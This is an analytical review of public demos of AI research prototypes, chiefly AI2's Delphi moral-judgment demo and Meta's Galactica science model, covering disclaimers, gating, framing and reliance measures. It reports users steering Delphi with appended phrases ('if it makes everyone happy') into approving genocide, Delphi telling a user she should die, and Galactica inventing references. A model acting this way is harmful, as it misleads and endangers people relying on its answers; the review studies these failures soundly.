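# Releasing research prototypes that give advice or judgments: cases, safeguards and evidence

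## What a prototype release is and what its safeguards are meant to do

A research prototype is an AI system that its makers build to study a question, not as a finished product. Outsiders usually learn of it from a paper, but sometimes the makers also release a public demo, a web page or app where anyone can enter text and read the system's answer. People can end up using such a demo for advice even if nobody planned it that way. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, gave moral judgments on situations that visitors described. Other prototypes have answered scientific questions or given personal advice.

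Visitors may mistake the output for expert opinion, so makers add safeguards to these releases. A disclaimer is a statement that the system can be wrong, or that people should not use it for some purpose. Gated access limits the release to people the makers select, approve or admit from a waiting list. Framing covers the name, wording, interface and publicity from which people learn what the system is and how to interpret its output.

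*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, published by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, classes such cases as "research releases". (A foundation model is a large model on which others build applications.) The category covers demos that fall short of commercial equivalents in function, performance and robustness, and that would need much more work before anyone could sell them. Visitors can't easily tell that a demo falls short in these ways when its web page is well made.

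Researchers have several reasons to open a prototype to the public. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary case in which researchers have trained a chat model on internet conversations and want to put a small demo of it on a website. They might want to collect data, with users' consent, on how people talk to the model and where it fails, or to help the public learn what current models can and cannot do. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, adds scrutiny as a reason, because developers know their own system best but rarely have the range of expertise needed to foresee its effects, and large numbers of outsiders probing a demo can expose flaws. Publicity is another reason, since a demo that people can try reaches more of them than a paper does.

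These motives can conflict, because scrutiny requires visitors to try to break the system, and realistic data has to come from people using it in earnest, which a disclaimer discourages. Keeping a prototype closed can also hinder other researchers. Google's researchers withheld their chat model Meena in 2020, citing safety, and Dinan and colleagues observe that other groups had trouble reproducing the work.

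### The range of release choices

Solaiman sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Control shifts from the maker to the user as releases become more open.

| Release choice | What outsiders get | What the maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed, or paper only | At most a description and examples the maker picked | Everything |
| Staged release | A series of versions or steps, with time between them | Hold back the next step |
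| Hosted access, including a public demo | A page or app that takes input and returns output | Watch use, filter answers, switch the system off |
| Access through an API, a channel for other programs | Queries to a model on the maker's servers, sometimes with fine-tuning | Track accounts, limit use, revoke access |
| Downloadable weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Little beyond a licence that is hard to enforce |
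| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | The same |

OpenAI's 2019 release of the language model GPT-2 is the standard example of staged release. Makers can also add gating, which limits access to approved users, to a hosted, API or downloadable release. Gating works best when the model stays on the maker's servers, because the maker can then revoke access. Solaiman points out that approved users can still share screens, passwords or the model files with others. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in steps, with a hosted version before the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

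A more open release does not necessarily reach more people. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people have the money, skills and tools to use it). Anyone may download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running the model locally takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, at an initial cost of about $200,000. A free chat page needs only a browser. So a public demo of a system that gives advice, though less open than a release of its weights, may reach far more people who have a personal question and no technical background.

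### The step each safeguard acts on

A wrong answer does harm only after a person has taken several steps, and different safeguards act at different steps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on false but plausible AI output, distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, whether or not the check finds the error) and reliance (letting the answer affect a decision). Someone can doubt an answer and still use it, or reject it without checking it.

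Before any of these steps, a person has to reach the system and form some idea of what it is. Gated access keeps out people who might take the output at face value, or at least keeps their number small while the makers watch. Framing presents the system as an experiment or a toy, so that people don't see it as an oracle when they ask their first question. A disclaimer is meant to make people skeptical while they use the system, in the hope that they will check its output.

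That hope depends on readers having something to check. They can look up a citation but have no comparable way to check a moral verdict, so a disclaimer on a verdict encourages doubt without offering a way to resolve it. The length of a disclaimer also matters. Dinan and colleagues warn that users could skip a very thorough account of a chatbot's limits, and cite research on privacy notices in which those of medium length informed people best.

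An organisation that posts a disclaimer often markets the same system, and Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting a tool as reliable can suppress the skepticism the disclaimer is meant to raise. In a prototype release, the disclaimer may appear at the foot of the page, while the system's name and the press release encourage readers to trust the system.

None of the three changes what the model writes. To change that, makers need measures such as filters, retrieval from checked documents or human review before an answer goes out.

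### What "it worked" can mean

People who say that a safeguard worked may mean any of four things. They may mean that users rely less on wrong answers, which requires an experiment with known errors to establish. They may mean that the system gives fewer bad answers, which testers can check without users. They may mean that the public does not misunderstand what the system is, which can be checked through surveys and by reading what users and journalists write. Or they may mean that the maker avoids blame in court or in the press.

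Success on one count does not guarantee success on the others. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models, all from 2024, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using its ordinary resources. Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

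A safeguard's effect on users can differ from its effect on who is held legally responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Blanchard and colleagues take this as a sign that disclosure gives an organisation limited protection. The case is only indirect evidence about prototypes, because the chatbot was a customer service tool and the airline argued that it was a separate entity, not that users had been warned. A notice that no user reads may still help the maker defend itself in court.

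### Overreliance, appropriate reliance and how to measure them

Overreliance is acting on a system's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts handing a task to a system when that is undesirable. Underreliance is ignoring output that is right. Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. These terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A person in a hurry, for instance, can follow a system that they do not much trust.

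Most experiments borrow a design from research on human advice. A participant answers a question, sees the advice and answers again. Where the answers are numbers, researchers compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 200 sweets, the system estimates 300, and the person settles on 260. The weight of advice is (260 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.6, so the person moved 60% of the way to the system's estimate. A value of 0 means the person didn't move, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. If the advice equals the first guess, the trial has no score because the denominator is zero.

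The weight of advice doesn't measure whether following the advice improved the person's estimate. If the jar holds 290 sweets, the person's error fell from 90 to 30, but if it holds 210, the error grew from 10 to 50. The weight of advice is 0.6 in both cases, so a study of overreliance has to score right and wrong advice separately.

For yes-or-no questions, the counterpart is the switch fraction: among people whose first answer differs from the advice, the share who switch to the advised answer. If 100 people answer, 40 already agree with the system, and 24 of the other 60 switch, the switch fraction is 24/60, or 40%. Counting everyone who ends up agreeing would give 64%, but 40 of those 64 people agreed before they saw the advice.

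A warning can reduce overreliance and still leave people worse off. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a person working alone would get half of any set of them right. A general warning makes this person follow the system less often, even on questions it gets right, so they get fewer answers right overall. A more specific warning would instead show them where the system tends to fail.

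| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 | 77 |
| General warning | 48 | 12 | 68 |
| Pointed warning | 72 | 6 | 83 |

With the general warning, the person acts on a third fewer wrong answers, which would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance. But the person also rejects 24 correct answers and gets only half of those questions right unaided. If people follow a share *f* of all advice regardless of its quality, the share of correct decisions is *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *p*, where *s* is the probability that the system is right and *p* is the probability that the person is right alone. Lowering *f* raises that share only when *s* is smaller than *p*.

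A weak prototype may well meet that condition, in which case blanket distrust is the right response. A maker might also accept the loss of accuracy when acting on wrong advice is dangerous and missing right advice is only inconvenient. The table counts all errors equally, although in most real decisions some errors matter more than others.

These calculations assume there is a right answer, but relationship and career advice often has no agreed standard. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures also fit conversational systems badly, since influence builds up over many turns and a user may accept an argument while rejecting the recommendation it supports. They propose measuring outcomes instead, by checking whether the person reached their goal and is well, if necessary days or weeks later. This suits personal advice better, but moral judgments remain hard to evaluate because people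 who disagree about the verdict will often disagree about what a good outcome would be.

### Published guidance on releasing AI research

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It recommends that researchers discuss the likely consequences of their work in their papers, that leaders review those consequences early, and that journals set up a separate review for risky papers. One of its cautionary examples is an experimental medical chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that reportedly encouraged a mock patient to commit suicide. However, it focuses on publication and leaves common protocols for deploying products to later work. The Partnership's page for the group behind the white paper, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, still presents the 2021 text as the group's result.

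The Partnership on AI published *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023, and the latest update on the guidance's page dates from July 2024. For research releases of chatbots and other fairly capable models, the minimum practices include testing for foreseeable unintended uses, disclosing limitations, monitoring public feedback and having a process for restricting or retiring the model. For specialised narrow models, monitoring is recommended but isn't a minimum practice. A demo that answers only moral questions might seem to count as narrow, but the Partnership tells developers to choose the more capable category when in doubt. The 2023 edition lists both hallucination and "over reliance leading to unsafe use" as risks, but none of its 22 guidelines is specifically about advice.

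There is little evidence on whether such guidance prevents harm. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, describes a later report that builds on the Partnership's work and covers 13 model providers. More is now known about how people use the models, but the prevalence of harms and serious incidents is still unknown.

Solaiman's 2023 paper on the release gradient mentions medical advice in passing, as a field where experts should start working on the risks while systems are still weak. Its successor, *Beyond Release*, is about access in general.

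The oldest guidance on conversational systems, by Dinan and colleagues, is also the guidance that deals most directly with advice. It calls unsafe advice in safety-critical situations the "Impostor effect". In an example from an earlier study of voice assistants, a participant told Apple's Siri about taking the opioid OxyContin and asked how many drinks were safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking until ten was fine. That study's researchers rated the potential harm as death, although Siri had said nothing false about alcohol. Dinan and colleagues think systems should recognise such situations and, for instance, consult a human expert. For releases in general, they offer eight headings as a non-binding aid to deliberation, including the intended use, the likely audience, outside viewpoints and a channel for complaints. The Impostor effect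 covers medical questions and emergencies, but not moral verdicts or relationship advice that puts nobody in immediate danger.

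## Delphi: a public demo that passed moral judgments

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research laboratory in Seattle, released Delphi on 14 October 2021 as both a public demo and a paper. Visitors typed a situation or a question and got a short verdict such as "it's rude" or "it's okay". Within a few weeks the site had received about three million queries, many from people trying to make it fail. By then the researchers had reworded the page, added warnings and changed the model.

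### How Delphi produced a verdict

The Delphi team built on UNICORN, a version of T5-11B that researchers had already trained further on commonsense questions. T5-11B is a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team chose UNICORN because moral judgments often depend on knowing how the world works. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (a 2025 journal article by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues) gives the example of asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, which nobody can judge without knowing what a live wire does.

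Delphi's moral training used the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations that the team assembled from existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Dear Abby, a newspaper advice column, and from Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they have behaved badly, but paid crowdworkers made the judgments. In the source datasets that recorded the workers' demographics, most workers were educated, white and American.

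Each training example paired a text with a judgment. If the text described a situation, the judgment was a class (positive, negative, or "discretionary", meaning up to the individual) and a phrase such as "it's good". Other examples gave a moral statement to agree or disagree with. For instance, the answer to "women cannot be scientists" was "no, women can". About 28,000 examples compared two actions and marked the more acceptable one. After training, the model produced the same kinds of judgments for text it had never seen, without giving reasons.

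Many training examples added context to a simple action, and Delphi learned to change its verdict when the context changed. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the July 2022 revision of the original paper, that Delphi answered "it's rude" for ignoring a friend's phone call but "it's ok" for ignoring a friend after a fight. Its verdict could also change with details that should not matter, such as whether someone practised drums at 12:15 pm ("okay") or 12:30 pm ("rude").

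### Accuracy in the laboratory and in public

The original paper, *Delphi* (2021), reported that the model's accuracy was up to 92.1%, and the later versions report 92.8%. To get this figure, the team tested Delphi on 1,000 random examples that it had not seen in training. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. The score therefore measures agreement with crowdworkers, and a model could score highly by reproducing their prejudices.

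Plausibility is also a fairly lenient test. Delphi picked exactly the right class for a described situation (positive, discretionary or negative) 80.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 93.5% when the team merged "positive" with "discretionary". Delphi was better at separating wrong acts from acceptable ones than at telling praiseworthy acts from merely permitted ones.

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 79.5% without examples. GPT-3's large gain from so few examples suggests that part of Delphi's lead came from having learned what sort of answer these annotators give.

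In public use, accuracy fell to a little over 80%, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*. The article doesn't explain how anyone measured this, so the drop of roughly twelve points is only approximate. (The resemblance to the 80.4% above is a coincidence, since that score came from laboratory examples.)

The main reason for a drop is that the laboratory examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, whereas visitors chose their own questions and many tried to trip the system up. One of those datasets also deliberately left out divisive cases. Jiang and colleagues say that the Norm Bank had too few examples on some of the subjects visitors asked about, including race and trade-offs such as mass killing for a greater good. Even without hostile users, accuracy fell when situations became more complicated. Delphi scored 88.7% on 259 situations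 to which the team had added varying amounts of context.

An error rate that looks modest in a paper can also produce many bad answers in a heavily used demo. If slightly under 20% of three million queries went wrong, the site gave more than half a million bad answers, and users could pick the worst ones to post.

### The first days online

The early page described Delphi as "a computational model for descriptive ethics", in wording that *Ask Delphi* (Downes, 2021) copied on 17 October. Descriptive ethics studies what people believe is right or wrong, not what actually is. Most visitors probably didn't know the term, and the rest of the framing suggested that Delphi was making moral judgments of its own. The site was named after an oracle, and its answers began with "Delphi says". *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (The Verge, 2021) noted that each answer came with a link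 for sharing it on Twitter.

Downes tried several examples and found the answers generally good, with some poor ones on trickier questions. Other users looked for failures and quickly found them. The Verge reported that Delphi called eating babies "okay" if one was "really, really hungry" and approved of a white supremacist slogan. The comparison feature ranked being straight as more acceptable than being gay. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) described two queries about a man walking towards the user at night. Delphi answered "it's okay" when the man was white and gave a racist answer when he was black.

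Adding certain phrases to a description could change Delphi's verdict on almost anything. "Without apologizing" made it call even a description involving pancakes rude, while "if it makes everyone happy" made it approve even of genocide. Jiang and colleagues explain that harmless phrases which usually accompany good actions could wrongly reverse a verdict.

Delphi also failed on questions that were not worded to trick it. In *Can a machine learn morality?*, a New York Times article, Metz (2021) describes a psychologist who asked whether to kill one person to save others. Delphi said yes for saving 100 people and no for saving 101. A software developer asked whether she should die so as not to burden her friends and family, and Delphi answered that she should. Metz doesn't say whether she was testing the system or meant the question seriously. Delphi could not distinguish between the two either,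 which is the danger Dinan and colleagues had described for advice in safety-critical situations.

Some people also misunderstood the project's purpose. GeekWire reported that many seemed to think AI2 was developing a new ethical authority, and blamed the way Delphi was presented. Yejin Choi, who led the project, called this reaction irrational and compared Delphi to a child learning right from wrong, whom nobody would take for a moral authority. The comparison is weak because Delphi was named after an oracle and its judgments were published on a website.

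### What changed, and in what order

The accounts differ slightly on when the disclaimers appeared. Metz presents the disclaimer as a response to complaints. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, two philosophers writing for the Carnegie Council, say the site added one "within days". But both articles from the week after the launch already mention disclaimers, as if they were part of the demo. The table puts the reports in order.

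| When | Wording and warnings | Model and features | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 17 October | "A computational model for descriptive ethics" | Original version | Downes |
| By 20 October | A disclaimer that the program is for studying the "promises and limitations" of machine ethics; answers still begin "Delphi says" | Comparison of two actions apparently switched off | The Verge |
| Same week | A notice that Delphi is in beta and not for advice; a newer one that it guesses an average American's opinion | Comparison of two actions gone | Futurism |
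| Shortly after the first disclaimer | Three boxes to tick before asking anything | Version 1.0 replaced in steps, up to 1.0.4 | Allen and Karlan |
| By late November | "A research prototype"; "says" replaced by "speculates"; a warning not to use the output as advice | Some answers differ after updates | Metz |

Delphi most likely went online with a description of its research purpose but no explicit warning against using it for advice, and such a warning was most likely added within six days. The wording changed from "says" to "speculates" later, since The Verge still quoted "Delphi says" on 20 October. Metz's summary does not separate these changes. A notice about the research purpose may have been there on the first day, since the sentence Downes copied could have been only part of the page. The December newsletter from AI2 (2021) dates the release to November, but several of these reports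 had appeared before then.

The team updated the model over the same weeks, including by adding filters. Dawson (2021) found in *An ‘ethical’ AI trained on human morals has turned racist* that by 4 November the genocide query returned "It's wrong", although a bias about country names remained. Allen and Karlan noticed that version 1.0.4 no longer condemned people for violently mashing potatoes, as version 1.0 had.

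Since the wording, the tick-boxes and the model changed almost together, nobody can tell from this episode how each one affected users. The new answer about genocide must have come from the filters or a change to the model. But if fewer people took Delphi for an authority in December than in October, the reason could have been the disclaimer, the word "speculates", more sensible answers, or press coverage of how bad the earlier ones were. Separating these explanations would have required showing different versions of the page to different visitors and asking them what they thought Delphi was. None of the accounts mentions such a test, or any measurement of whether visitors followed the verdicts.

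The press coverage gives a little evidence of how well the disclaimers worked as framing. Futurism quoted the notice against using Delphi for advice, as well as Liwei Jiang, the paper's first author, explaining that the team had not built it to advise people. Although the writer had clearly read the warning, the headline still said that scientists had built an AI to give ethical advice. Headlines are written to attract readers, so this one is weak evidence of what ordinary visitors believed.

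Karlan told Futurism that people who knew little about AI would see "Delphi says X" and give the statement moral authority despite any disclaimers. He offered no data for this prediction, but he did identify a conflict between the disclaimers and the form of the answers. The later change to "speculates" addressed that conflict more directly than another disclaimer would have.

### Whether the researchers should have expected it

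Allen and Karlan argue that the flaws were foreseeable. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because of its racist and sexist posts, and they think anyone who even vaguely remembered this should have expected users to provoke Delphi too. They concede that Delphi was less vulnerable than Tay because it did not learn from its users in real time. They say Delphi's researchers admitted in a blog post that they had made mistakes and had not expected people to be so adversarial.

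The charge seems right about the kind of failure, though not about every example. The original paper had catalogued possible biases, as Karlan acknowledged to Futurism, so the team knew that the model could produce prejudiced answers. It apparently underestimated how many people would look for them and how quickly. The team could clearly have left out the comparison feature, which the public demo offered at launch. The 2022 revision says that comparing actions "is not the intended use of Delphi" and moves the feature to an appendix.

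Allen and Karlan also worry that visitors who are not trying to break the system might never come across its flaws, and might then be more inclined to trust it. Anyone who reads an answer in favour of genocide can see that the system is unreliable. Once the team has removed the most absurd answers, a visitor with an ordinary question has fewer signs that the next verdict could be wrong. Nobody tested whether this happened with Delphi, but the possibility is a reason not to judge the updates only by how many embarrassing answers they removed.

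AI2 told GeekWire that it was adjusting its review process for future public demos. The article gives no details, so it is unclear whether the changes concerned testing, presentation or the decision to release a demo publicly at all.

### What the researchers learned from the queries

The demo gave the team data that a paper alone could not have provided. By July 2022 it had received more than four million queries, and the team used some of them to find and correct gaps in the Norm Bank. It selected 78,131 queries, of which about 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other social identities such as religion and nationality. At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The team then trained a new model, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and the resulting 200,000 question-and-answer pairs.

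To compare the two models, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted an error whenever a model disagreed with a statement. Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements (about 105) and Delphi+ on 0.7% (about 55). Accuracy on the Norm Bank stayed about the same.

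| Groups in the statement | Delphi, errors | Delphi+, errors |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| Socio-economic status | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | 2.30% |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% | 0.13% |
| Disability | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| Religion | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Gender | 0% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 0% | 0% |

The largest improvement was for statements about poor people, homeless people and other groups defined by wealth or class. Errors about religion doubled, but from a very low level. Rewording the statements reduced errors more than the new training did. When the statements said that people *should have* a right, the original Delphi disagreed with only 0.19% of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the plainer wording, without "should", had led the model to describe the world as it is.

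This test is weak evidence of how Delphi+ would have fared with the public. The original model made no errors on sexual orientation in the test, yet the demo's comparison feature had ranked being straight above being gay, so a model can agree with every right in a list and still give a bigoted answer to a differently worded question.

The researchers also used hostile queries from the demo to test a hybrid system, which combines the trained model with written moral rules. The hybrid first rephrases a query such as "mass genocide for greater good" and splits it into parts. Delphi then judges each part, rating "achieve a greater good" positive and "mass genocide" negative. The system adds judgments from rules such as "do not kill", marks which judgments contradict each other, and looks for the final verdict that leaves the fewest serious contradictions. This improved accuracy by 3.7% on hostile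 queries but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary Norm Bank examples. The system displays the intermediate judgments, so a researcher can see where a bad verdict came from.

Solaiman gives probing by outsiders as one reason to open a prototype, and these results support it. They don't show that Delphi had to be open to everyone from the first day. Invited testers could have supplied many of the hostile queries, though probably with less variety, but they would not have shown how the general public understood the site.

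### Describing moral opinions and issuing judgments

Most of the public criticism concerned particular answers, but Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the task itself in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They consider any model built to make moral judgments "unsafe at any accuracy", even one trained on better data.

Talat and colleagues distinguish between describing people's morals and telling people what is moral. A survey of how many people disapprove of lying is descriptive. They accept that the Norm Bank might be useful for work of that kind if its makers compared it with established methods such as surveys and behavioural experiments. But Delphi outputs verdicts on new situations. A moral judgment ranks some ways of acting above others, so they hold that a system that generates such judgments is prescriptive, whatever its makers call it.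 They cite the demo's disclaimer in a footnote but don't think it changes this.

Talat and colleagues also argue that averaging many people's opinions is a problem if the output is prescriptive. They deny that morality works like guessing an ox's weight at a fair, where the average of many guesses can come close because there is a true weight. Majorities have supported slavery, and in parts of Europe today many people approve of discrimination against Roma. Societies change such views through argument, but a model trained on existing judgments gives people who disagree no way to take part. No one can hold the model responsible for its verdict, the crowdworkers never saw the situation it judged, and the researchers can say that they only modelled other people's opinions.

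They also doubt that all of the Norm Bank is about morality. Delphi answered "it's bad" when asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a matter of health. A visitor who gets the same answer about a health risk and a betrayal cannot tell which kind of judgment Delphi is making.

Jiang and colleagues replied in their 2022 revision, whose authors also included the philosopher Regina Rini, that Delphi describes what people tend to think. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and publishes the most common answers by country. Publishing those answers doesn't mean the survey's staff endorse them. Moving from "most people think this is wrong" to "this is wrong" would take a further argument. Jiang and colleagues say they don't make that argument and don't support using Delphi to decide how to act.

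The comparison with the survey works better for the Norm Bank than for the demo. Readers of a survey report learn who was asked, in which country, and how many disagreed. A visitor who reads Delphi's "it's wrong" doesn't learn that the opinion comes mostly from American crowdworkers, or whether they were nearly unanimous or almost evenly split. The demo could have come closer to a survey by answering, for instance, that most American annotators would probably call the act rude.

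Talat and colleagues argue that a guide to what is right cannot be built from conflicting judgments. Jiang and colleagues have a better reply to this objection. They say that moral philosophers usually begin with conflicting intuitions and revise them, together with general principles, until they fit. Jiang and colleagues take this method, called reflective equilibrium, from John Rawls. Only the finished principles have to be consistent. But they admit that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in this way, so their reply defends the possibility of a later system rather than the one visitors used in 2021.

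Olson argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a system that learns only from what people think must "get lucky" with the people it learns from to give ethical answers. Jiang and colleagues largely accept this, which is why they added human rights as a standard and tried the hybrid.

### Can a disclaimer answer the objection?

A disclaimer can, in principle, turn a judgment into a description by attributing it to other people. "This is rude" is a judgment, but "most Americans would call this rude" is a claim about Americans, which a person who sees nothing wrong with the act can make sincerely. So Talat and colleagues go too far if they mean that no context could turn a generated judgment into a report. Delphi's notice, which described its output as a guess at what an average American might think, was an attempt to supply that context.

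The notice was in the wrong place because it was on the website, while the answers spread through social media, helped by the site's own sharing link. Someone who saw only a shared verdict might not know whose opinion it was supposed to be. Replacing "says" with "speculates" added a hedge to the answer itself but still didn't identify whose opinion it was.

Calling Delphi's output descriptive does not excuse its errors, because a description also has to be accurate. One of its answers was that genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. That is appalling as a moral judgment, and it is also false as a report of American opinion, since very few people believe it.

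The corrections raise a harder problem, because after making them the team could no longer present the demo as simply reflecting what people think. A survey organisation is supposed to report any prejudice it finds, but the Delphi team tried to remove it by choosing which answers to relabel and by treating any disagreement with human rights as a mistake. Crowdworkers still supplied the new labels, so Delphi+ remained partly a record of opinion, but the researchers decided which opinions needed correcting. The filters against racist answers took the demo further from recording opinion, though filtering such answers was surely better than showing them to the public. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in part that they did more than record opinion, calling their aims "primarily descriptive" with some allowance for countering bias.

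The warning against using Delphi for advice addresses how people use a verdict but doesn't change what the verdict means. It may reduce reliance, or help AI2 if someone complains, but it doesn't give anyone a way to contest a judgment or find out who is answerable for it. Talat and colleagues' objections on those two points would remain even if every visitor read and followed the warning.

### What became of the demo

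By July 2022 the original web address was running Delphi+. The demo has probably closed since then, although the evidence is indirect. The developer of *delphi-ai*, a small npm package that let other programs send queries to Delphi, has marked it "permanently broken".

In 2025 Jiang and colleagues released the code, the trained models and the Norm Bank for anyone to download. AI2 can no longer filter the answers or make users tick a box first, as it could with the demo. However, few people with a moral question are likely to install the model.

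The authors have also changed how they describe Delphi's limits. In 2022 they wrote that it was not intended as a source of ethical advice and should not be used as one. An earlier statement, quoted in Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, also ruled out using the model or the demo for moral advice. The 2025 article says that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" for everyday ethical decisions, and leaves it to theorists and society to debate whether an improved successor might one day give such advice. "Not ready" suggests that better technology could fix the problem, and Talat and colleagues deny that it could.

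## Galactica: a science model withdrawn within three days

Disclaimers had a better chance of working on Galactica, a language model for science, than on Delphi, because readers can look up a scientific reference but not a moral verdict. Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on 15 November 2022. It responded to prompts with literature reviews, encyclopedia articles, lecture notes or answers to questions. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after scientists posted convincing Galactica articles that contained false claims and invented references.

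Eight people at Papers with Code, a group inside Meta's AI research division, built the model. Their paper, *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), describes five versions, with 125 million to 120 billion parameters. The team trained them on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from about 48 million scientific papers. The rest included textbooks, encyclopedias, computer code, chemical formulas and protein sequences. The team hoped that selected sources would produce a better model than the unselected web text used to train most language models at the time.

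Galactica was meant to relieve information overload by combining information from different papers, a task that search engines leave to the reader. Taylor and colleagues expected language models to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

### How the model came to invent references

Like other language models, Galactica calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Training raises the probability of the tokens that appear in real papers. A model learns the form of a paper well, including its headings, cautious tone and reference layout, because that form recurs in millions of documents, while a particular finding may appear in only a few.

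Galactica generated references in the same way. In the training text, the team put each cited paper's title between two markers. When Galactica reached a point where a paper would normally cite something, it generated a title token by token. Such a title can begin like one real paper's and end like another's. The team also tried using a code for each paper. Titles led to more accurate citations than codes, but the smaller models were more likely to make titles up.

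Taylor and colleagues tested how often the largest model named the right paper and compared it with search methods that pick a paper from an index.

| Task | Number of items | Galactica, 120 billion parameters | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine-learning concept | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| The same for concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
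| Name the paper cited at a given point in a text | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Galactica won every comparison, but its mistakes could be worse because it could return a paper that did not exist. When a search method picks the wrong paper, the paper is still real, so the reader can open it and reject it. At the 51.9% rate, an article with five references would have all five right about 4% of the time (0.519⁵ ≈ 0.04), if the errors were independent. The third task is probably too strict, since more than one paper can often support the same sentence.

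The public demo was less accurate than it could have been. Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised its "temperature" to 0.7. This setting controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature *T*, a token with probability *p* is chosen with a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose the right next word of a title has a probability of 50%, and two wrong words have 30% and 20%. Close to temperature 0, the model almost always picks the right word, but at 0.7 it does so only about 57% of the time. The higher setting improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. Taylor thinks this is why people concluded that generated citations don't work, though the team's own tests had already produced plenty of wrong ones.

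### The promise and the warning

The site made bold claims about the model alongside blunt warnings. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) reproduced the site's description of the model, and VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) quoted the list of tasks that Meta advertised. AI Business's *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* reproduced the fine print that came with every output.

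| Promise | Warning |
|---|---|
| It can "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge" | "Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text" |
| "A new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe" | Nothing guarantees that the output is true or reliable |
| It can "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" | The text may look authentic and confident but be subtly wrong, above all on technical subjects |

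The last two warnings paraphrase ActuIA's summary of the site's limitations page. The page also told visitors to check a language model's output before following its advice.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, promoted the tool on Twitter by comparing it to driver assistance. He said it would not write papers by itself but would greatly reduce the mental effort of writing them. But a writer who asks for the literature on an unfamiliar subject cannot spot the tool's mistakes the way a driver who can see the road notices the car drifting.

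The promise was much easier to act on than the warning. The site offered to do a specific task and gave users a box to type in. Following the warning meant verifying the output, and verifying a summary of twenty papers meant reading them, which was the work the site offered to save. Only people who already knew the subject could check the output and still save that work. Taylor and colleagues used Galactica to suggest missing citations for their own paper, and they could recognise a bad suggestion. A student, or a scientist from another field, had to either trust the summary or do the reading. Checking that a reference existed was easier, but a real reference could still be attached to a false claim.

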